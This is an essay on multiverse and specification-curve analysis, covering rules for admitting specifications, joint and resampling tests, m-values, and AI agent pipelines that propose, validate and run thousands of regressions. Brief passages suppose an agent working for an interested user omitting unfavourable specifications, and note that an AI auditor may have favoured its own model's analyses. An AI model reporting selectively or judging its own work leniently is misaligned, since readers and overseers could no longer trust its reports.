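A requirement to report every reasonable analysis is hard to apply until someone decides which analyses are reasonable. In the dispute over ideology, each side defended a different set of models. Bertran and colleagues write that researchers still struggle to define "reasonable" without rationalising afterwards, and to stop people from building a multiverse selectively. Methodologists have proposed several rules for which analyses to include, but applying them takes judgement, so it also matters who applies them.

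### Rules for membership

In the 2020 journal version of their specification curve paper, quoted by Linde and colleagues, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson say that specifications should be "theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant". A specification is theoretically justified if it is a sensible test of the hypothesis, and statistically valid if the method suits the data and the study design. It is redundant if it repeats another specification in different notation. The first two conditions judge each specification on its own, so a specification can meet both even if the researcher knows of a better one.

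tpmorris considers this a very low bar. Some analyses that clear it rest on much less plausible assumptions than others, and some are rather silly without being invalid. Ideally the better ones would get more weight, but he expects that any attempt to quantify plausibility would start an endless argument. His own conditions for a sensitivity analysis compare each alternative with the others:

1. It must target the same estimand.
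2. It must be able to give a different answer, which rules out the same analysis under another name.
3. If the answers differ, the researcher must be unsure which one to bet on.

Del Giudice and Gangestad also compare alternatives. They ask whether a researcher would expect them, before seeing results, to be interchangeable by some stated criterion. As Short et al. explain, the criterion can be that the alternatives measure the same construct, test for the same effect, or estimate it with similar precision. Each alternative then falls into one of three types:

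- Type E (equivalent) alternatives belong in the multiverse.
- Type N (non-equivalent) alternatives do not all belong, and the researcher drops the less justifiable ones.
- Type U (uncertain) alternatives are optional, depending on whether the multiverse is exploratory.

Two options can both be common in the literature without being equivalent. In a memory test, psychologists may score people by the proportion of correct answers or by d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose half the items are old and half are new. One person recognises 90% of the old items and claims to recognise 30% of the new ones, and another scores 80% and 20%. Both are right 80% of the time, but their d′ scores are 1.81 and 1.68. Proportion correct measures overall accuracy, while d′ separates memory from a readiness to say yes.

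If nobody removes unsuitable options, the combinations containing them multiply, and the multiverse becomes what Del Giudice and Gangestad call a "black hole". If each of five forks has one sound option and one unsound option, only one of the 32 combinations is sound throughout. With a sixth such fork, it is one in 64. Each added fork makes the chart look more thorough but makes the sound estimate harder to find.

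Strict selection isn't always right, though. Short et al. distinguish a defensible specification, which could pass peer review as a paper's only analysis, from one that is equivalent to the others. Explaining why the studies in a field fail to replicate requires all the defensible specifications, because researchers use them. An agent reporting a single finding is usually trying to establish how firmly the data support one particular effect, so it needs the narrower set of equivalent specifications.

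### An example with a confounder and a mediator

Suppose an agent has survey data on exercise and depression and must estimate the total effect of an extra hour of exercise a week on depression. Chronic illness is a confounder, because ill people exercise less and are more depressed. Sleep is a mediator, because exercise reduces depression partly by improving sleep. The dataset has two measures of depression on the same scale, a self-report questionnaire and a clinician's rating after an interview.

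Let the true relationships, with invented numbers, be as follows:

- An extra hour of exercise directly lowers depression by 0.3 points.
- It also raises the sleep score by 0.5 points, and each of those points lowers depression by 0.4, which makes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points through sleep.
- Ill people score 4 points higher on depression, and the share of people who are ill falls by 10 percentage points with each extra hour. Leaving illness out therefore adds a bias of 4 × −0.1 = −0.4.

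The total effect is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. An agent that treats both controls as optional gets four different estimates. The last three columns show the verdicts under a strict reading of each rule.

| Controls | Estimate | Simonsohn and colleagues | Del Giudice and Gangestad | tpmorris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | Excluded: known bias | Type N | Fails condition 3 |
| Illness | −0.5 | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
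| Sleep | −0.7 | Excluded: known bias, and removes part of the effect | Type N | Fails conditions 1 and 3 |
| Illness and sleep | −0.3 | Excluded: removes part of the effect | Type N | Fails condition 1 |

The model without controls fails tpmorris's third condition because a researcher who knows that illness is a confounder would always bet on the adjusted estimate. The model with both controls is good, but it belongs in a separate multiverse because it estimates a different quantity, the direct effect.

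The first rule leaves the most room for interpretation. A lenient reader could call all four models statistically valid, because each is a correctly computed regression with ordinary control variables. With two measures of depression, that reader would admit eight specifications. The largest estimate would be three times the smallest, which would look like large uncertainty about the total effect. But only the models that control for illness and nothing else estimate that effect.

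The rules also differ on the choice between the two measures of depression. If nobody has compared the measures, they are Type U, and tpmorris would admit both because a researcher wouldn't know which to believe. If a new study then shows that clinicians' ratings are much more accurate, the questionnaire becomes Type N and fails tpmorris's third condition. It still passes the conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues because it remains a valid measure of depression. All three rules would reject a third option that only converts the questionnaire score to a percentage.

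These verdicts depend on knowing what causes what. Poor sleep may also make people exercise less, in which case sleep is partly a confounder and leaving it out causes bias too. A survey conducted at one point in time can't settle this. Short et al. report that researchers disagree about control variables in general. Some treat them as one more fork, especially in observational studies where confounding is the main worry, while Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that different sets of controls often answer different questions. No membership rule can resolve that for exercise and sleep without someone who knows the subject.

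### The author

Whoever ran the analysis is the obvious person to decide which specifications are reasonable, since they know the data best. Linde and colleagues worked this way when they reanalysed a study of whether news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. They chose six decisions that they thought another researcher could plausibly have made differently, which gave 144 combinations, and every estimate was positive. This is good evidence that the direction of the result does not depend on those six decisions, but it is not evidence about decisions they did not vary.

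Linde and colleagues point out that there are innumerable ways to draw a random sample from a dataset, so every multiverse includes only some of the possible analyses. They recommend concentrating on the most important combinations, but acknowledge that choosing these is itself a form of analytic flexibility, so they suggest preregistering the choice.

Preregistration stops authors from changing the set of specifications after seeing the results, but they can often guess beforehand which ones will support the answer they prefer. Someone who expects a control variable to remove the effect can, in good faith or bad, register a list that omits it. An agent acting for a user with a stake in the outcome may do the same. The author's list is therefore a reasonable first draft, but someone independent needs to check it.

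### Panels and crowds

When a panel of independent raters judges the alternatives, the author can no longer exclude a specification alone, and readers can see where the raters agree and disagree. Heyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a four-step tutorial on this method, which *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes as crowdsourcing the question of which analysis paths are equivalent. In the exercise example, a divided vote on whether to control for sleep would show readers a disagreement that a single author's decision would hide.

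A many-analysts study can also show how popular each choice is. tpmorris suggests weighting analyses by the probability that qualified researchers would choose them, which such a study estimates from its teams' choices. But ten yes-or-no decisions produce 2^10 = 1,024 possible analyses, and organisers can hope to recruit tens of teams at best, so no team would choose most of these analyses. The teams also differ in expertise.

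A specification can be popular without being valid. Short et al. note that expert consensus is still a judgement, limited by what the participating experts know, and that a systematic review of past practice inherits publication bias. If most researchers in a field share a bad habit, a panel drawn from that field may approve it.

Panels are also slow. The AI system described below proposed between 138 and 266 options per paper. Ten people rating each option once would make 1,380 to 2,660 judgements per paper, before considering which options can be combined.

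### A field-wide guide

In their guide, Short et al. (18 authors from disciplines including psychology, sociology and neuroscience) standardise the procedure and leave the options to each study. A researcher first lists the decisions and their options, then rules out combinations that don't make sense and records why. For instance, a strict rule for removing outliers may be fine on its own, but not when combined with a small sample and a complex model. The order of the steps can also matter. The researcher may then narrow the set to equivalent specifications, and preregisters the set and the reasoning behind it. A companion tool, SMART, takes researchers through these steps and keeps a record.

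The guide also allows specifications to be excluded based on empirical tests, for example when a way of processing the data yields unreliable measurements. It warns against preferring specifications that produce larger effects, because measurement bias can enlarge an effect.

Which options are defensible depends on the participants, data quality and task, so Short et al. do not list approved ones. They also report unresolved disagreements about their central concept. Some critics say that any change in processing alters the data, so no two specifications are strictly equivalent. Others would replace the three types with a continuous scale.

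A journal could check whether an agent had followed such a procedure and given a reason for every exclusion. Two agents could still both follow it and submit different multiverses, and the guide makes that disagreement easier to find but doesn't resolve it.

### A separate AI validator

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had an AI agent that had not proposed any of the options decide which were reasonable. They studied ten published papers from a leading management journal, using the data and code the papers' authors had shared. For each paper, one agent listed every plausible option at every decision point in the analysis, including options it suspected were wrong. A second agent, the validator, rated each option valid, questionable or invalid and gave a written reason. It did this before any other agent had estimated the alternatives, so it could not favour options based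 on the results they gave in this study.

The validator used a rubric based on the conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues. To be theoretically justified, an option must estimate the quantity that the paper's main claim is about. An option that estimates something else can stay in the report under its own label but does not count for or against the claim. For statistical validity, the rubric explicitly lists some faults, such as controlling for variables that the treatment may have affected. To avoid redundancy, the validator merged options that are algebraically the same.

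| Rating | Options | Share | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 952 | 51% | Eligible for the multiverse |
| Questionable | 624 | 34% | Kept and flagged |
| Invalid | 281 | 15% | Excluded, with the reason on record |

The validator combined the valid options from only the four to eight forks it rated most consequential, fixed each remaining fork at one option, and added a limited number of questionable options. The selection still depended on a judgment of what was important, as it did with Linde and colleagues.

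In three of the ten papers, which Gao and Xiao keep anonymous, the validator rated the authors' own headline choice invalid:

- Paper A controlled for variables measured after the policy change it was studying. Two of them shifted at the date of the change, so they may have been effects of the policy. Without these controls, the typical estimate was about half the published one.
- Paper C studied a treatment that varied between geographic areas, but calculated its standard errors as if smaller units had received the treatment independently. Calculating them at the level of the areas raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150.
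- Paper D relied on a subsample defined by a choice that people made after the treatment, which removed nearly all the treated observations from the later period.

These are recognised problems, and a careful human referee might have raised any of them. But Gao and Xiao had already decided that controlling for later variables and calculating standard errors below the level of treatment were invalid, and their rubric lists both as grounds for rejection. The validator did the useful work of detecting that each paper did one of these things. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has much of the control over which specifications count as reasonable.

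Bertran and colleagues instead used an AI auditor, which scored complete analyses on 13 criteria, such as whether the analysis targeted the right estimand and whether its conclusions matched its evidence. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models under review, and it rejected 18% of that model's analyses, compared with 26% to 48% for the others. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured methods like its own. We can't tell which from the rejection rates. Bertran and colleagues accept that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone chooses, and that nobody yet knows how best to evaluate such auditors.

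### When the judges disagree

Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company. The two validators gave the same rating to 221 of 334 options that appeared in both lists (66%). Two judges rating at random in the proportions of the table above would agree on about 40%, but the comparison is rough because all 334 options came from forks that the first validator had picked for its multiverse.

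One validator called an option valid and the other called it invalid in only 17 cases. The remaining 96 disagreements were about whether an option was questionable. Agreement was higher on statistical technique (74%) than on what to measure and whom to include (60%), the choices for which knowledge of the subject matters most.

Gao and Xiao then asked a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge four of the papers. For Paper B, all three models agreed that the standard errors must reflect the level at which treatment varied, a question with a textbook answer. The three models did not reach a consensus on Papers A, D and H, which Gao and Xiao had chosen because the first two models disagreed. For Paper H, the first model chose a test based on redrawing the random assignment of treatment, and none of its 180 specifications was significant. The second model chose a bootstrap, which simulates new data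 from the existing data, and 38% of its specifications supported the published claim. The third model also preferred the bootstrap and rated the first model's test questionable.

The low agreement among Miao and colleagues' human reviewers suggests that human experts may not provide a more reliable standard. Gao and Xiao also have no estimate of how often their validator raises a false alarm. Estimating this would require papers with known strengths and faults.

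An "invalid" rating is therefore best treated as an objection with a reason attached. When the reason is a settled rule, as in Paper C, the author should have to explain why the rule doesn't apply. When specialists disagree, as in Paper H, dropping one side's option would understate the field's uncertainty. A report could put all contested options in a separate block, print each objection with the author's reply, and give the results with and without that block. Gao and Xiao want authors to be able to inspect and dispute an assessment before anyone publishes it, and they reject its use as an automatic verdict.

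### Choices that are missing from the list

All these judges can rate only options that someone has proposed. A journal might therefore want agents to work through a standard list of forks, which would make their reports easy to compare. Balaji and colleagues object that a fixed list leaves out choices nobody anticipated and so understates uncertainty. They report that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 decision items recovered from AI analyses into fixed categories, about a third did not fit. They also report one example in which a decision outside the categories changed the conclusion.

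The one-third figure doesn't appear in the March 2026 version of Bertran and colleagues' paper, so it presumably comes from the later journal version. Balaji and colleagues also credit that paper with an 86% pass rate in AI review, but the March version reports 67%, and 86% matches Miao and colleagues' result. Even if a third is right, it is only a count of items, and many of the roughly 370 may have had no effect on any result.

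Gao and Xiao give a clearer example of a missing fork that mattered. In Paper I, the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends before the treatment. The first model controlled for this in every specification, but the second never proposed that control. The published claim held up in 10% of the first model's specifications and 46% of the second's. In all the cases Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out a fork made the paper look more robust, although leaving out an option that supports the claim would make it look less robust.

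Lists written by AI can also omit methods that people use. In a separate trial, Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents a set of questions about financial markets that human teams had already studied. Every agent estimated changes over time by fitting a trend line, and none calculated relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had done. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged trend lines, which could explain part of the difference.

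Gao and Xiao recommend pooling proposals from several models, which would have caught the missing control in Paper I but not the missing human method. A standard list is still useful as a minimum. Reporting rules could require agents to address every fork on the list and declare any other choice in their code. Reviewers could then add the choices that matter to the next version of the list.

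## Summarizing and testing thousands of specifications

Drawing a conclusion from a table of reasonable specifications can mean summarizing thousands of rows. Every row uses the same data, so a chance pattern that makes one specification significant tends to make similar ones significant too. The significant rows therefore can't be counted as if each were a separate test.

If there is no effect and each of 1,000 specifications has a 5% chance of a false positive, 50 will be significant on average. If the specifications were independent, the number would nearly always fall between 36 and 64. If they were all the same regression, none would be significant in 95% of datasets and all would be in the rest. Real multiverses lie somewhere between these extremes. Steegen et al. found that 42% of specifications were significant for religiosity in the second fertility study, but we can't tell from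 that figure alone whether chance might have produced it.

Averaging the estimates adds little information either. If k estimates have the same standard error σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If 1,000 estimates each have a standard error of σ and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their average has a standard error of 0.95σ, only about 5% smaller than that of a single estimate.

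Simonsohn and colleagues give an example from a field experiment in which economists sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names or other names. Black names received fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when Simonsohn and colleagues reassigned the names at random, so that no real effect remained, about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also gave 90 estimates with the same sign.

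### Twelve specifications and three conclusions

How to summarize the specifications is itself an analytic choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent evaluates a maths tutoring programme using a school test and a national exam, both marked out of 100. It can score the school test in three ways and the exam in one, and it can define the sample in three ways, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 specifications. The standard error is 1.1 points for each school test estimate and 2.0 for each exam estimate.

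| Outcome | All pupils | Without pupils missing an earlier score | Without the two smallest schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| School test, raw score | 1.9 | 2.3 (significant) | 1.6 |
| School test, corrected for guessing | 2.0 | 2.4 (significant) | 1.7 |
| School test, without the hardest question | 1.8 | 2.2 (significant) | 1.5 |
| National exam | −2.4 | −1.8 | −3.0 |

The median estimate is a gain of 1.75 points, so tutoring seems to help. Only three of the 12 specifications (25%) are significant, so the benefit looks unproven. An average that weights the school test and the exam equally is −0.2, so there seems to be no benefit.

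An agent could defend any of these summaries. A few extreme estimates have little effect on the median, the count allows for sampling error, and the weighted average avoids counting the school test three times. The choice of weights also affects the result. Weighting each estimate by its precision (one over the squared standard error), for example, gives a gain of 1.5 points.

Orben and Przybylski used the median of a specification curve to argue that technology use was hardly more closely associated with poor well-being among teenagers than regularly eating potatoes. Semken and Rossell (2022) reanalysed the data in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* and found associations in opposite directions. In a US survey, teenagers who watched more television were less likely to have thought about suicide, while heavier users of electronic devices were more likely to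 have done so. In a British survey, heavier social media use was associated with lower well-being as rated by teenagers and higher well-being as rated by their parents. In each case, combining the two associations gave a figure near zero, which hid them both. None of these associations shows causation.

### How a joint test works

A joint test is a single significance test of the whole set of specifications. The researcher reduces the specification curve to one number and works out how often data with no effect would produce a number at least as extreme. The 2020 version of the method offers three such numbers:

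- the median estimate;
- the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction;
- the average Z-statistic.

Some software uses Stouffer's Z, which divides the sum of the Z-statistics by √k, instead of the average, which divides it by k. For a fixed set of specifications, both give the same p-value in a resampling test.

No simple formula gives the distribution of these numbers, because the specifications are neither independent nor parts of one model. In an experiment, the researcher can produce the distribution by shuffling:

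1. Estimate every specification on the real data and calculate the summary.
2. Shuffle the column that records who received which treatment, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Estimate every specification on the shuffled data and calculate the summary again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled datasets with a summary at least as extreme as the real one.

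Shuffling removes any effect of the treatment but keeps the overlap between specifications, so the test accounts for their correlation. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the storms' names 500 times and estimated all 1,728 specifications each time. Their 2015 version of the test used the share of estimates with the predicted sign instead of the average Z used in the 2020 version.

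| Finding | Median estimate | Predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names receive fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names benefit less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

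Almost 99% of the hurricane estimates had the predicted sign, but a share that high would not be unusual if names had no effect. In the last row, only the median is significant at the 5% level, so the conclusion depends on the choice of summary statistic.

The shuffling test assumes that any storm could have received any name. That is doubtful here, because all names before 1979 were the same gender, so a storm's name was linked to its year. Shuffling only within the later years would have been safer.

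### Joint tests for observational data

In observational data, nobody assigned the supposed cause at random. Shuffling hours of exercise among survey respondents would break the link between exercise and depression, but also the link between exercise and chronic illness, which the regressions have to adjust for. The researcher instead changes the outcome so that each specification's estimate becomes zero:

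y* = y − b̂x

Here x is the supposed cause, y is the outcome and b̂ is the specification's estimate. If b̂ is −0.5 depression points per weekly hour of exercise, the researcher adds 1.5 points to the score of someone who exercises for three hours a week. The researcher then draws respondents at random with replacement, re-estimates every specification on the same draw, and calculates the summary. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a software guide, suggests repeating this about 1,000 times.

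Resampling also protects the joint test against specifications with faulty standard errors. In a supplement to the 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues simulated count data that violated the assumptions of Poisson regression. Each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, but the joint test's false-positive rate stayed at or just above 5% with all three summaries.

### What a rejection means

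A significant joint test only allows the researcher to say that the null hypothesis is false in at least one specification, as *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) points out. The test doesn't identify that specification or show that most of the others agree with it. A non-significant joint test doesn't establish that the effect is zero.

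The specification with the real association may also be biased. Semken and Rossell simulated 1,000 observations in which a treatment had no effect, but a control variable affected the outcome and was correlated with the treatment. Leaving out the control gave an estimate of about 1, while including it gave about 0. The median of the two estimates was 0.5, and the joint test rejected the null hypothesis in all 100 simulated datasets.

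Simonsohn and colleagues' rules exclude specifications with a known bias, but researchers often don't know which controls they need, so they include specifications with and without them. The joint test can't identify which of these specifications are biased.

### Singling out specifications

A reader usually wants to know which specifications show an effect. Picking the significant ones from the table would be p-hacking. Girardi and colleagues' method lets a reader look at all the results, choose any specification that remains significant after adjustment, and still have at most a 5% chance of making even one false claim across the whole set.

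The method rests on a calculation for each person in each specification. For an ordinary linear regression, it is proportional to

ν = (x − x̂)(y − ŷ)

where x̂ and ŷ are the values of x and y that the control variables predict. The product is positive if someone's x and y are both higher than predicted or both lower. If x has no association with y beyond what the controls explain, positive and negative products should roughly cancel, and switching their signs at random should make little difference to the total. The adjusted p-values then come from four steps:

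1. For each specification, add up the products and divide by the standard error of the sum to get a score.
2. Toss a coin for each person to decide whether to reverse the sign of their products, apply the same tosses to every specification, and recalculate the scores.
3. Record the largest score in any specification, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 1,000 times. A specification's adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest score was at least as large as its own.

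Suppose the best of 500 specifications has a score of 3.1, which on its own would give p = 0.002. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would raise the p-value to almost 1. But if the specifications are similar, their scores rise and fall together, and the largest of 500 is not much larger than a typical one. If the largest score reaches 3.1 in 38 of 1,000 repetitions, the adjusted p-value is 0.038, and the reader can single out that specification.

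The method also gives a p-value for the whole set and a lower bound on the share of specifications with a real association. The bound might be 30%, for example, without identifying which specifications those are. Girardi and colleagues note that the bound sometimes detects more associations than the individual p-values do.

These guarantees hold only if the researcher fixes a list of reasonable specifications before running them. An agent that adds specifications after reading its early results loses the guarantees unless it reruns the final list on new data. The method also can't detect confounding, so it could single out any of the eight regressions in the vitamin D example.

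The original method also doesn't suit observations that come in groups, such as survey respondents from the same country. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends it by switching signs for a whole group at once. Its error control is reliable only when there are many groups, so millions of respondents from a handful of countries would not be enough.

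Statisticians have not settled on one way to test many specifications together. *Global p-Values in Multi-Design Studies* (2025) combines the specifications' p-values directly, on the grounds that existing methods of combining them often have little power or rely on arbitrary functions. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) tests several treatments and outcomes and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of claimed findings that are false. Limiting this rate usually detects more real effects than trying to avoid any false claim, but readers have to accept that some of the claims may be wrong.

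### The m-value

With the m-value, Miao and colleagues measure how unusual one reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. Let t₀ be the reported estimate or Z-statistic, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a distribution Π of acceptable analyses of the same data. Then

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Suppose agents have logged 1,000 specifications, and 20 of them gave an estimate at least as high as the reported one. The smaller tail is 20/1,000 = 0.02, and m is twice that, 0.04. Each agent produces many related specifications, so Miao and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in m by resampling whole agent runs. Treating the 1,000 specifications as independent draws would instead give a standard error of 2√(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.009.

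The Agentic Bootstrap is a method for estimating Π. For the immigration question, it pooled every specification from the agents with opposed personas and from 20 neutral agents, then removed those that failed the AI review, which left 4,392. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses gave anything from a strong negative effect to a significant positive one. The exercise cost about $100.

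Miao and colleagues then compared 897 specifications reported by 42 human teams with this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, whereas 5% and 1% would be expected from random draws from the agents' distribution. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But the human teams may just have analysed the data differently, since about a fifth of their specifications used types of model that the agents never tried. Miao and colleagues also report p-values below one in a billion for the difference between the human results and the agents' distribution. These overstate the evidence, because the test treats the 897 specifications as independent draws even though each team supplied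 about 21 of them on average.

### What the m-value depends on

The value of m depends on which agents generate the distribution. Suppose the 1,000 specifications in the earlier example came from neutral agents, and that 8% of the specifications from agents with a favourable persona reach the reported estimate. If favourable agents had supplied half of the 1,000, the count would be 10 + 40 = 50 and m would be 0.10 instead of 0.04, with the same data and reported analysis.

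Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the agents' software, personas and prompts. To see how much, they rebuilt the distribution using Codex with GPT-5.4, and 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. That is good agreement, but most results were far from the threshold, and two unrelated classifications that each flagged 13.5% of the results would agree about 77% of the time by chance. The instructions also gave the agents seven kinds of choice to vary, and Balaji and colleagues observe that this prescribes much of the range of analyses they explore.

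A small m-value shows only that a result is atypical, which is not evidence for or against an effect. If nearly all the agents in the exercise example forgot to control for chronic illness, the one specification that controlled for it could have a tiny m-value and still be the right one. A large m-value doesn't rule out selection, which the replay correction of Gunsilius and colleagues measures.

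### Duplicates, weights and subsets

In the tutoring example, the three ways of scoring the school test are nearly duplicates. If the agent lists only the raw score, six specifications remain and the median falls from 1.75 points to −0.1. The average that gives each test half the weight is −0.2 either way. A joint test remains valid with duplicates, because the shuffled datasets contain them too, but the duplicates determine which outcome it mostly measures. Semken and Rossell give an example with ten outcomes, nine of which are similar questionnaire items, so an average that weights all ten equally mostly reflects those nine.

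An agent can deal with this by grouping similar specifications and giving each group equal weight, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Semken and Rossell prefer to report each combination of treatment and outcome separately. For the tutoring programme, a reader would see gains of about 1.9 points on the school test and losses of about 2.4 on the exam, and could ask why the results differ.

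Semken and Rossell propose using the data to weight models that differ in their control variables. Each model's weight is proportional to e^(−EBIC/2), where the EBIC is a score that falls as fit improves and rises as variables are added. A model whose score is 10 points lower than another's gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight. In their simulation, nearly all the weight went to the model with the necessary control, and the bias disappeared.

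But a model that predicts the outcome well doesn't necessarily estimate the right quantity. In the exercise example, sleep predicts depression, so with enough data this method would favour the model that controls for both illness and sleep. That model gives the direct effect, −0.3, but the total effect is −0.5. Semken and Rossell say they estimate associations rather than causal effects. For a causal question, the agent needs to decide which controls are appropriate before it weights any models.

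If the multiverse is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest estimating a random subset of a few thousand specifications. This loses little precision. With a random 1,000 out of 100,000, the estimated share of significant specifications would be within about three percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. The subset must be random, and a joint test must use the same subset in every shuffled dataset.

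### Naming the summary in advance

Simonsohn and colleagues point out that researchers can preregister the whole specification curve. If they also name the summary they will test, they can't switch to another one after seeing the results. A researcher free to choose could report the finding about résumé quality with p = 0.030 and leave out the p-values from the other two summaries, 0.13 and 0.162. With three summaries, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is between 5% and 15%. Researchers who don't name a summary in advance can correct for the choice by comparing the smallest of the three p-values with the smallest of the three in each shuffled dataset.

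Under either remedy, an agent can still choose which specifications to list. An agent that has committed to the median can get 1.75 points by listing three scorings of the school test, or −0.1 by listing one. The agent therefore has to fix the list, the grouping of duplicates, the weights and the summary together. For an m-value, it must also commit to the model, the personas, the prompts and the review used to decide which analyses to keep.

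A prompt may still lead an agent to depart from its verdict rule, which turns the estimates into "supported" or "not supported". If the complete table labels the outcome, sample and controls in every row, a reader can apply the original rule or try another summary. The choice of summary is therefore less damaging than selective reporting of specifications. Readers can't recover the individual estimates from a single figure, such as the survival rate that Gao and Xiao calculated for ten papers.

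## The cost when each branch is a statistical analysis

Gao and Xiao calculated those survival rates with a system they call agentic multiverse analysis. Their study shows what a multiverse requires under favourable conditions, with shared data and regressions that a computer can usually fit in seconds. The remaining work is deciding which analyses to run, writing the code and checking it.

### How agentic multiverse analysis works

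A different agent does each job, and no agent checks its own work. First, one agent drafts a file containing the paper's main claim and the published numbers to match, and a person reviews the file. The system then goes through six steps.

1. An agent reproduces the headline analysis. It has to come within 15% of the published coefficients before anything else can start. For all ten papers, the differences were about the size of rounding errors.
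2. A second agent lists the decisions and their options. It must tie each option to a named variable or file, so that the list contains only analyses that the data allow.
3. The validator rates the options, chooses which forks to vary and fixes the significance test. A script confirms that every option has a rating.
4. Another agent writes and runs a script that estimates every specification. If an option turns out to be impossible, the script records an error, and the agent may not substitute something similar.
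5. A reviewing agent compares the script with the validator's list and recalculates three specifications chosen at random. If it finds an error that makes the results untrustworthy, it sends the code back for repair and then reviews it again.
6. One agent looks up what the authors wrote about the forks that most threaten their conclusion, and reruns any check they describe. Another writes the report, using a script to generate every number.

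The code review found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. One agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomization test. Another had let the real effect contaminate a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agents caught them before a person looked at the code. Leaving out the review would make a multiverse cheaper, but readers could not easily notice the errors.

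### Sign, survival and invalidation

Gao and Xiao summarize each multiverse with three figures:

- The sign-consistency rate is the share of valid specifications whose estimate has the published sign.
- The survival rate is the share that have the published sign and also give p < 0.05 on the test the validator chose.
- The invalidation rate of a fork is the highest survival rate among its options minus the lowest.

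In Paper A, for example, 58% of the specifications with the published outcome definition survived, compared with 2% of those with an alternative definition. That fork's invalidation rate is 56 percentage points, so whether the result is significant depends heavily on which definition a reader accepts.

The ten multiverses contain 1,755 specifications. Papers D and F each have two parts, which Gao and Xiao scored separately.

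| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival rate | Largest invalidation rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 56.2 |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 25.9 |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 18.8 |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 31.2 |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | 14.6 |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | none survived |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | 66.7 |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | 35.1 |
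| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 34.5 |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | none survived |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 35.7 |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 92.7 |

Gao and Xiao describe support for the published conclusions as ranging from unanimous to zero, but the highest survival rate in their table is 78%, and any unanimous agreement is only about the sign of the effect.

Signs held more often than significance in every row, partly because a specification must have the published sign to survive. Significance is also easy to lose. If a published result has a Z-statistic of 2.2, an alternative with the same estimate but a 20% larger standard error gives 2.2/1.2 = 1.83, which is no longer significant. In Paper C, the median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one, yet only six of the 176 specifications survived. A low survival rate can therefore mean that the result depends on arbitrary choices, that the study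 was too small, or both.

The survival rate can mislead in other ways too. Paper B's rate is only 9%, but the paper also used a second research design, outside the multiverse, that compared cases close to a selection cutoff and gave much steadier support. Paper J has one of the better survival rates, but 90 of its 91 surviving specifications also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened. Paper E has no surviving specifications, and the reason matters more than the rate. Its published estimate came entirely from comparisons with groups that had already received the treatment, and without those comparisons, 78% of the specifications had the opposite sign.

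### Assurances that did not hold

In five of the ten papers, the authors made an explicit statement about robustness that their own data did not support. Three of the statements were that a particular choice made no material difference:

- One team wrote that calculating standard errors at the level of treatment assignment didn't change the results, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents did so.
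- Another wrote that the results were similar without some of the treated groups, but leaving those groups out moved the estimate to roughly zero.
- A third made a claim about the definition of the outcome that failed under the alternative definition.

In the other two papers, the problem was with a diagnostic check. One team called a diagnostic result harmless, although its own code's output contradicted this. The other published a diagnostic table that didn't match the sample used for the main result.

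These are better arguments for full reporting than a low survival rate, because they concern specific statements that anyone with the data can check. They don't show that the authors were dishonest. Analyses change during peer review, for example, and a sentence about an earlier version can stay in the text.

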